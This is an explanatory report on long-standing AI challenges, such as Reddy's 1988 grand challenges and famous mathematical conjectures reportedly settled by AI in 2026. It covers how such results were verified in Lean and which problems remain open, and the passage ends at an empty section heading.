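# Declared AI Challenges Still Unmet in 2026 and How Long They Have Stood

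## What a declared challenge is and how its age and progress are measured

Since about the 1950s, when artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field, people have tracked its progress by naming tasks that no machine could yet do. Some of these tasks came with prize money and a committee of judges. Others started as a remark in a lecture or a sceptic's example of something only a person could do. They range from making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen to settling famous conjectures. Several were met in 2026, including settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and winning the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This report covers the tasks that remain unmet as of 6 December 2026, how long each has stood and how close machines have come.

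A *declared challenge* is a task that a named person or body publicly set as a target for machines, or publicly said machines could not do. Its *declaration date* is the day somebody first did so, which may be long after the problem arose. For example, Bernhard Riemann published his conjecture in 1859, before computers existed. The *age* of a challenge is the time from its declaration date to 6 December 2026, or to the day a machine met it.

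The *pass criterion* is the stated condition that counts as success. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes that two experts applying such a criterion separately should reach the same verdict. Few historical challenges come close to that standard, and even a careful criterion can give the wrong result. In one test that Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but it failed under the test's written rules.

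A *model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. An agent's score therefore always depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise it even if the model stays the same.

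### Raj Reddy's list of 1988

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out grand challenges for the field in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI Magazine* published the address on 15 December 1988 as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988). The ages below are counted from that date. They are slightly too low because Reddy gave the speech before it was printed, and the age for chess is much too low because people had already been setting that target for decades.

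Reddy's list had six explicit items. Mani (2021) reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* after Reddy's thirty-year deadline had passed. Reddy had already given his own verdict in a 2019 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. The two disagree in places, mostly because almost every item can be interpreted in an easier or a harder way.

| Challenge | Easier reading | Harder reading |
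|---|---|---|
| World champion chess machine | Win one game against the champion: February 1996, after 7 years | Win a match: May 1997, after 8 years |
| Mathematical discovery | Find any new result: minor ones by 2021 | Find a major result: 2026, after 37 years |
| Translating telephone | Interpret live speech between some languages: by 2021, within 32 years | Interpret between any two of the top 100 languages with under 5% error: apparently open, but set only in 2019 |
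| Accident-avoiding car | Finish a long course without a driver: 2005, after 16 years | Cut the road-death rate by 80 to 90%: open after almost 38 years |
| Self-organizing system | Pass a school science exam: 2019, after 30 years | Assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic: apparently open after almost 38 years |
| Self-replicating system | No easier reading | Build a factory almost entirely from local raw materials: open after almost 38 years |

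Even chess, the clearest case, has two possible dates for when the challenge was met. Reddy, in *Grand Challenges in AI*, the abstract of the 2019 lecture, put the success in 1996. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov that year but lost the match 4–2. May 1997 is the better date, because Deep Blue then won the rematch 3½–2½ and its designers collected the Fredkin prize for beating a reigning champion.

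Progress on the mathematics challenge is hard to judge because it can be unclear whether a result is "major" and who discovered it. Thomas Hales relied heavily on computers to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, but neither Reddy nor Mani counted his proof, and both still listed the challenge as unmet. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clearly be major.

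The widest disagreement is about the car. Reddy, who set the challenge in 1988, considered it met in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile off-road course in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the original goal, as Mani restates it, was to cut the rate of fatal car accidents by 80 to 90%, which has little to do with a desert race. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell 51%, from 2.32 in 1988 to 1.13 in 2018, and NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates 1.10 for 2025. An 80% cut would mean a rate of about 0.46, so the challenge is still open by its original measure.

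Mani and Reddy reverse roles on the translating telephone. Mani thought it arguably complete, pointing to phone apps that interpret between two speakers, but admitted that slang, metaphor and a doctor's notes could still make them fail. Reddy kept translation on the unfinished list and attached the 100-language, 5% condition. Phones have since moved closer to the literal wording of the challenge. According to Google's *Use Voice Translate*, the Pixel 10 translates between English and ten other languages, including Japanese, in an imitation of the speaker's own voice. Android Authority, a technology site, found this "like magic, until it's not". Those ten language pairs are a small fraction of the 4,950 that a hundred languages make. Reddy's harder condition is really a new challenge declared in September 2019, so its age should be counted from then and not from the date of the original challenge.

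The "self-organizing" item required a system to read a first-year physics textbook and answer questions on it, and to assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic do it. Reddy counted the reading task as done in 2019, when the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo system scored over 90% on a New York science exam. That exam was for eighth-graders, who are about 13, and Aristo saw only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Language models now routinely answer university physics questions, so the reading task can safely be counted as met, though the exact date is hard to determine. Neither Reddy nor Mani reports a machine that had completed the assembly task.

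The remaining challenge is the self-replicating factory, which Reddy wanted for manufacturing in space. A small set of tools, perhaps with a few robots, would make nearly everything else on site. Mani found a "modicum of progress". The main example was a NASA contest in which software steered virtual robots around a simulated Moon.

### The hazard of a group and the hazard of one challenge

Age is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into it. Most people want to know the *hazard*, which is the chance that a challenge still unmet will be met within the next year. For a group of challenges, an estimate is the share of those open at the start of a year that are met by its end. If 20 challenges are open on 1 January and machines meet 5 of them by the end of December, the group's yearly hazard is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Challenges declared during the year are not counted until the following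 January.

If the rate held, about 15 would remain after one year, 11 after two and 8 after three, and the average wait would be four years. These projections are very uncertain because five out of twenty is a small sample. Even if every challenge had the same independent chance of being met, a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49% would fit the count reasonably well. The chances are also not independent, since a single new model may meet several challenges in a month.

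A group rate can also hide differences between challenges. Suppose ten of the twenty challenges each have an even chance of being met in any year and the other ten have no chance. The expected number met in the first year is again 5 out of 20. In the second year it is 2.5 out of 15, or about 17%. The rate drops because a smaller share of the remaining challenges are easy, although neither the machines nor the tasks have changed.

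A single challenge does not allow even this much, because its record is only a row of years marked "unmet", with at most one "met" at the end. On 1 January 2026, two items on Reddy's list, the major mathematical discovery and the self-replicating factory, had each gone 37 years without a success. Assuming a constant hazard, the estimate for both would have been below about 8% a year, because a higher rate would probably have produced a success by then. Machines met one of them within months and the other is still open, but no calculation on their records alone could have distinguished them, because the records were identical up to January.

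### Scores that rise, scores that stay flat and challenges with no score

A *partial score*, which measures how close machines are to meeting the pass criterion, might have separated them. A *trend* is a sustained rise in such a score, measured in the same way over time, so a jump between two versions of a test, or between a bare model and one with an elaborate harness, is not a trend.

Progress on some challenges can be measured by a score. One example from Reddy's own list is Aristo's exam. According to the lecture slides, *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019), methods that looked up relevant text answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, adding reasoning methods raised the score to 72.2%, and language models raised it to 90.7%. Scores can rise faster than this. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in published software, Anthropic reports a rise from 40%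 to over 80% in one year.

A rising score is only indirect evidence that the hazard has risen, though often it has. The last tenth of a test may hold most of the difficulty. Turning "80% and rising" into a chance of success next year would also require knowing how often other challenges were met within a year of reaching 80%, which is again a question about a group. The score may also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Road deaths per mile halved between 1988 and 2018, and Mani gives part of the credit to driver-assistance features and electronic stability control, but also lists airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving.

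Other challenges have a score that stays flat, as the same road-death rate now does. It was 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*, and 1.10 in 2025. This measure is far too coarse to show whether driverless cars have progressed. The robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, less than a hundredth of one percent of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. Even a flawless fleet of that size would leave the national rate at 1.10. A flat score can also come from a broken task, which Anthropic advises is the most likely explanation when a strong model scores 0% over many attempts.

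Some challenges have no usable score before success. Nine-tenths of a proof may turn out to be useless, and nobody can tell that it is nine-tenths until the rest exists. The same is largely true of the self-replicating factory, at least until someone builds part of one and measures what share of its own components it can make. For these challenges, a long period without reported progress doesn't indicate whether success will come next year or in a century.

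### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A *proof* is the strongest kind of evidence. If every step holds, the result is settled, and software can now check the steps. A proof alone does not show how much of the work the machine did or whether the same system could succeed on another problem.

With a *hidden test set*, examiners withhold the questions from developers so that nobody can memorise the answers. People can compare the scores from year to year, but the scores cover only what is in the test, which in Aristo's case was 119 questions from five years of exams. *Play* against an opponent is similarly narrow and hard to fake, provided that everyone agrees beforehand whether one game is enough.

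A *robot trial* shows that a machine did a physical job in a particular place. How much the trial shows about the machine's ability depends partly on the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 42% chance of three successes in a row, and a short video of the best try looks the same in both cases. It also depends on *autonomy*, meaning how much of the task the machine did without human help, including help from remote operators.

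*Deployed fleets* repeat a task huge numbers of times under ordinary conditions, which trials do not. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but an outside check found a similar reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles. IIHS could check only Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

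Fleet data provide weak evidence about rare events. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was equally dangerous would still have no deaths over that distance about one time in twenty by chance. Waymo therefore makes no separate claim about deaths, the outcome Reddy asked about. Fleet figures also apply only within the *operating domain*, the places, weather, roads and hours in which a vehicle is designed to work. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow.

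A *case report* describes one success. Mani, for example, retells how a deep-learning model picked the antibiotic halicin out of a library of known compounds and how researchers then confirmed its effect in mice. Such a report establishes that the success happened, but it rarely includes the number of failed candidates or enough detail to divide the credit between the model and the people who chose what it should search.

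In a *judged test*, people decide whether the machine did well enough. There may be no other way to assess essays, conversations and jokes. Anthropic ranks expert graders as the "gold standard" for quality but warns that they are slow and expensive. The result also depends on who the judges are and what they know to look for. *Surveys* are even less direct evidence, because they record what people expect, and they cannot show that a challenge is close to being met. But when a challenge has no score, informed opinion may be the only forecast available, and readers can check how accurate similar people's earlier forecasts were.

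## Famous conjectures proved by AI in 2026 and how the proofs were checked

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Simon made the prediction in a talk in November 1957, and the journal *Operations Research* printed it early in 1958. No computer did so within the ten years. In the early 1980s the Fredkin Foundation offered prizes for computer mathematics, including $100,000 for a major discovery by a machine. Reddy put mathematical discovery on his list in 1988.

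All three versions depend on what counts as "important" or "major". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The theorem was new and the program found the proof itself, so on a generous reading the prediction came true after 38 years. But the result mattered mostly to specialists, and Reddy still counted the challenge as unmet in 2019.

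There is no such doubt about the problems that AI settled in 2026. The challenge was 68 years old, counting from the printed prediction, when OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem on 8 September. It was about 43 counting from the Fredkin prizes, and 38 counting from Reddy's August 1988 speech presenting his list, or 37 from the speech's publication that December. These ages, in whole years, were the same when the Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November.

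One result from August was a discovery even in the strict sense, which might exclude proofs of these conjectures because people had posed them long before. A member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a different new theorem on the same subject, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

### What AI proved

The run of famous results began on 20 May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. AI also proved the cycle double cover conjecture that year, showing that any network in which no single link is the only connection between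 two parts has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. The best-known results came in the autumn.

| Date | Result | AI system | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier-Stokes breakdown, with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problems and launched the agents |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI model | Unpacked the proof afterwards |
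| 20 November | Navier-Stokes breakdown, with no outside force | Heavy use of AI models | Alpöge and Buckmaster directed the work |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude model | Alpöge guided the search |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Unreleased Anthropic model | Confirmed the argument |

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

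Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f any outside force on it. The famous question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the equations stop having a smooth solution after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Its official wording sets f to zero for a proof that flows stay smooth, but allows a smooth force for a proof that they can blow up.

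OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can break down when a force acts on the fluid. Howlett calls this a "controversial loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* The force is smooth, so the breakdown is not simply built into it. But whoever constructs the example can choose the force, so the theorem leaves open whether a fluid would ever break down without one. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University settled that question by proving the stronger result that the equations can blow up in three dimensions without a force.

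Both results build on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rough forces. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to extend that work to smooth forces for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Terence Tao (2026) explained that the method builds a solution in layers by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies each new layer until that layer dominates, and then the next layer is added.

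In the November proof for Navier-Stokes, by contrast, a computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this one of the expected paths to the result.

OpenAI's staff did much less of the mathematics. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Clay problems had been solved. They then set agents to work on every Clay problem still open and a few others. The agents had a solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check. The credit is disputed because the rumours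 may have been about Alpöge and Buckmaster's project.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever that sum is finite. Mathematicians extend the function to the other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. If none has a real part above some number θ, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most roughly x^θ. If the hypothesis is true, θ can be 1/2, the lowest value possible. There are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10^20, and the estimate would then be within 19 billion of the true count, an error of less than one part in 100 million.

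The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that θ is some fixed number below 1. Its proof was the most notable of 377 results that OpenAI released together on 6 October. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this one. The proof combined familiar concepts in a surprising way, though experts had expected it to need new ones.

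Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, covers the full Riemann hypothesis and the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7, much as they use the zeta function to study all primes. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" sometimes refers to wider families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

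The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, that it maps into itself. A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space, and a linear operator moves its points in a way that respects addition and scaling. In complex spaces of finite dimension greater than one, such a subspace always exists. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no in infinite dimensions by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

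### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, but no readable proof. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Most of its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics.

The process starts with a formal statement of the theorem. The author then writes a proof, usually with the help of small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps. Lean expands this into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed logical rules. Only the kernel has to be right, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If a tactic has a bug or an AI model writes nonsense, some step won't follow and the kernel will reject the proof. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026)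 describes two mathematicians who settled a $1,000 Erdős prize problem with a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote for them.

The kernel accepts *axioms*, statements taken as true without proof. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, so checkers list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can always pick an element from a non-empty collection, and grouping equivalent objects together makes them equal. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on those three.

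A kernel could have a bug, and an AI system that makes millions of attempts might find it. Leonardo de Moura (2025), Lean's chief architect, answers that nobody has to trust Lean's kernel, because anyone can export the finished proof and run it through a checker written by someone else in another programming language, or write a new one. According to the Lean project's timeline, a public benchmark for such independent checkers launched in April 2026.

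The Riemann proof was a severe test of this system. It consists of 175,187 files, and the exported version is about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of it without errors within hours of the announcement. Lean's kernel accepted every file, as did three independently written checkers, one of which, con-leche, took just over three minutes. The problems Sutherland met came from the tools. Five files exceeded one checker's default time limit but passed once he raised it, and an older version of con-leche could not read one kind of definition.

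The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities released *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, which a malicious author could use to fake a pass. The exported file contains only data, so it can be checked without that risk. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

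A few of the slowest checks were still running when the communities published this, but a shorter proof soon made them less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it and that it proves the same theorems as the original.

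Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months, and that about eight hours after posting it Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems. By comparison, checkers had accepted a far longer proof in about the same time. Mathematicians have started to rely on this speed. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

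### What people still have to confirm

Lean can verify that a proof proves its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means the same as the conjecture. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there and the statement excludes that point.

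The statement is short enough for any number theorist to check by eye, but it relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function, the complex numbers and much else. If someone redefined zeta as a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in that file, including the definitions it uses.

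That leaves Mathlib's own definitions, which experts had read long before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in March 2025, about twenty months before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit it. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same theory to prove known theorems about primes, which would have been difficult with a faulty definition.

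A further check doesn't require trusting anyone's reading of the zeta function. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and it involves little beyond whole numbers and logarithms. A mistake in the definition of zeta would almost certainly have made the derivation fail.

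A correct formal proof may not verify the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but it does not check the paper's reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so experts can still check one short statement, which is all that the Riemann proof requires.

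Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Alpöge has said that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it takes thirteen key steps from the Lean code without proving them in ordinary mathematical language.

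### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Whether it is fair to say that "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" depends on who supplied the ideas, and the best evidence is Alpöge's own account. He says the argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, m times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d/m solutions.

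Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge saw how two quite different ideas fitted together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a full setting that resembled it. That led the pair to consider chains of *theta lifts*, which are a standard way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each link would stand in for one repetition. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge says this was one of tens of suggestions that astonished him, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Claude also supplied most of the expertise in areas that he did not know well. His timeline runs for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

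This account is the recollection of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. But Alpöge had good reason to claim more credit for himself, and he admits he doesn't understand parts of the proof, which is hard to explain unless Claude found them.

It is less clear how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August. According to its paper on the by-product theorem, a different colleague, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the work that time. Claude succeeded three months later with Alpöge, a specialist, which suggests that he made a difference. But the model may also have improved by then, and Alpöge could build on results that had appeared since August. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting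 new theorems out of AI, and suspects that his skill and his access to better models and more computing power both played a part.

The Riemann proof is better described as "a mathematician with AI proved it" than as "AI proved it". Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* similarly files it under "AI-assisted mathematics". "AI proved it" fits OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result better, since the staff picked the targets and the agents found the proof. It also fits the invariant subspace problem, where an Anthropic model found the argument and people confirmed it. The Simon and Newell prediction was therefore met in 2026 even without counting the Riemann proof. The distinction also matters for the prize money, but the Clay Institute has not decided, according to its president in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

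### Whether earlier scores gave warning

AI systems' scores on mathematics tests rose quickly in the two years before these proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one short of a gold medal. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. When the institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-style problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model solved about 40%.

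These figures are not quite a trend in this report's sense, because the systems, time limits and computing budgets varied. OpenAI announced about 25% on FrontierMath for its o3 model in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% when it tested the released version. The overall direction was still clear. But the scores could not be used to predict when AI would settle a famous conjecture, since every question on these tests has an answer that somebody already knows.

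People who had seen the scores still expected a long wait. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

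Progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be measured by θ, the lowest proven upper bound on the real parts of the zeta function's zeros. Mathematicians showed in 1896 that no zero has a real part of exactly 1, but for the next 130 years nobody could prove a bound below 1. OpenAI's October result did so for the first time, and the bound reached 1/2, the lowest possible value, 45 days later.

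## Famous mathematical problems still open

The seven problems below apparently remain open as of 6 December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the first four.

| Problem | What it asks | Posed | Years open | Notable partial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check? | 1971 | 55 | An algebraic version, by AI, November 2026 |
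| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind? | 1950 | 76 | One highly symmetric family of shapes, by AI, 2026 |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | Does a certain function reveal how many independent fractional solutions an equation like y² = x³ + ax + b has? | 1965 | 61 | The two simplest cases, by people, 1980s |
| Yang–Mills | Do the equations behind the strong nuclear force make rigorous sense, with a minimum mass for every particle? | 2000 | 26 | A two-dimensional version, by people, before 2000 |
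| Goldbach | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | 1742 | 284 | A tighter limit on exceptions, through the Riemann proof, 2026 |
| Twin primes | Are there infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2? | 1849 | 177 | Infinitely many pairs at most 182 apart, by AI, September 2026 |
| Collatz | Halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Does repeating this always lead to 1? | 1937 | 89 | Every start up to 2^71, by ordinary computing, 2025 |

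Each age runs from the year a mathematician posed the problem to others, but the problems are much younger as challenges for machines. The four Clay problems have been declared AI challenges for at least about three months, since OpenAI disclosed its attempt on all the open ones in September 2026.

The evidence that these problems remain open is stronger for some than for others. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November. In October, Lewulis's *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) described the information needed for twin primes as "well beyond our reach". The evidence for Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, Yang–Mills, Goldbach and Collatz is indirect. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine quoted Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford calling the quasi-Riemann proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics "by quite a margin", which would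 be odd if AI had already settled any of these four. A proof since then would probably have drawn as much attention as the Riemann proof did, but this inference rests only on the absence of reports.

There are also rumours of unpublished proofs. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that some results were supposedly too dangerous to release. In September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeated rumours in *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026) that OpenAI was close to settling the Hodge conjecture and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were close to settling Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. Cao, in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, repeated a different rumour, that OpenAI had a counterexample to Hodge. OpenAI actually announced a proof of a special case, which is evidence for the conjecture. The rumours don't change any problem's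 status because nobody can check an unpublished proof.

### P versus NP and its algebraic version

The P versus NP problem is whether two classes of problems are equal. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but hard to find. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, but Kurt Gödel had raised much the same issue in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

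In 1979, Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP that compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for the permanent. Valiant's conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is that no fast method exists, at least among methods that only add and multiply.

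On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by Claude, and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Claude's proof gives a lower bound of about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n-by-n table, ignoring a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of n is exp(k log n) for some constant k, so both bounds eventually exceed every power. Both are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses.

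*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, according to Claude's paper, P versus NP itself remains open. Besides adding and multiplying, an ordinary program can look at individual digits and choose its next step accordingly, so a limit on algebraic methods does not carry over to ordinary programs.

Mathematicians have also proved that some families of methods cannot separate P from NP. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) lists three such barriers, dating from 1975, 1994 and 2008. The new proofs end with *diagonalization*, which constructs an object that differs from every candidate on a list in at least one place. Aaronson thinks this is how they get past the 1994 barrier. But the 1975 barrier means that diagonalization alone cannot settle P versus NP, and Aaronson cannot yet explain how the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of that barrier.

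The year's results may not all support the same answer to whether P equals NP. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem in NP takes exponential time. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP then fell from 97% to 95%, and rose to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

### How weaker theorems can stop short

Solomon Lefschetz proved the Hodge conjecture in its simplest case, for features called degree-2 Hodge classes. The whole conjecture would follow if every other Hodge class were a combination of products of these. David Mumford and John Tate tried to prove it this way in the 1960s, until Mumford found a four-dimensional shape with Hodge classes that are not such combinations. Lefschetz's theorem was therefore not enough to prove the whole conjecture.

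Mumford's example is one of the CM abelian varieties, a family with unusually many symmetries. OpenAI has now proved the conjecture for the entire family. Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026), a Russian online newspaper article, uses this result as its example of AI proofs that specialists struggle to check. Most shapes covered by the conjecture have far less symmetry, so a method that relies on symmetry may not extend to them.

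The 1980s methods for the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture handle equations with at most one independent solution of infinite order. They construct a particular solution, but the construction yields nothing useful when there are two or more independent ones.

Progress on Goldbach's conjecture can be roughly measured by the number of possible exceptions. Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood showed in 1924 that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, at most roughly √x even numbers below x can fail to be the sum of two primes. The November 2026 proof made this result unconditional. But a single exception would disprove the conjecture, and the bound still allows about ten billion below 10^20.

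### The shrinking gap between primes

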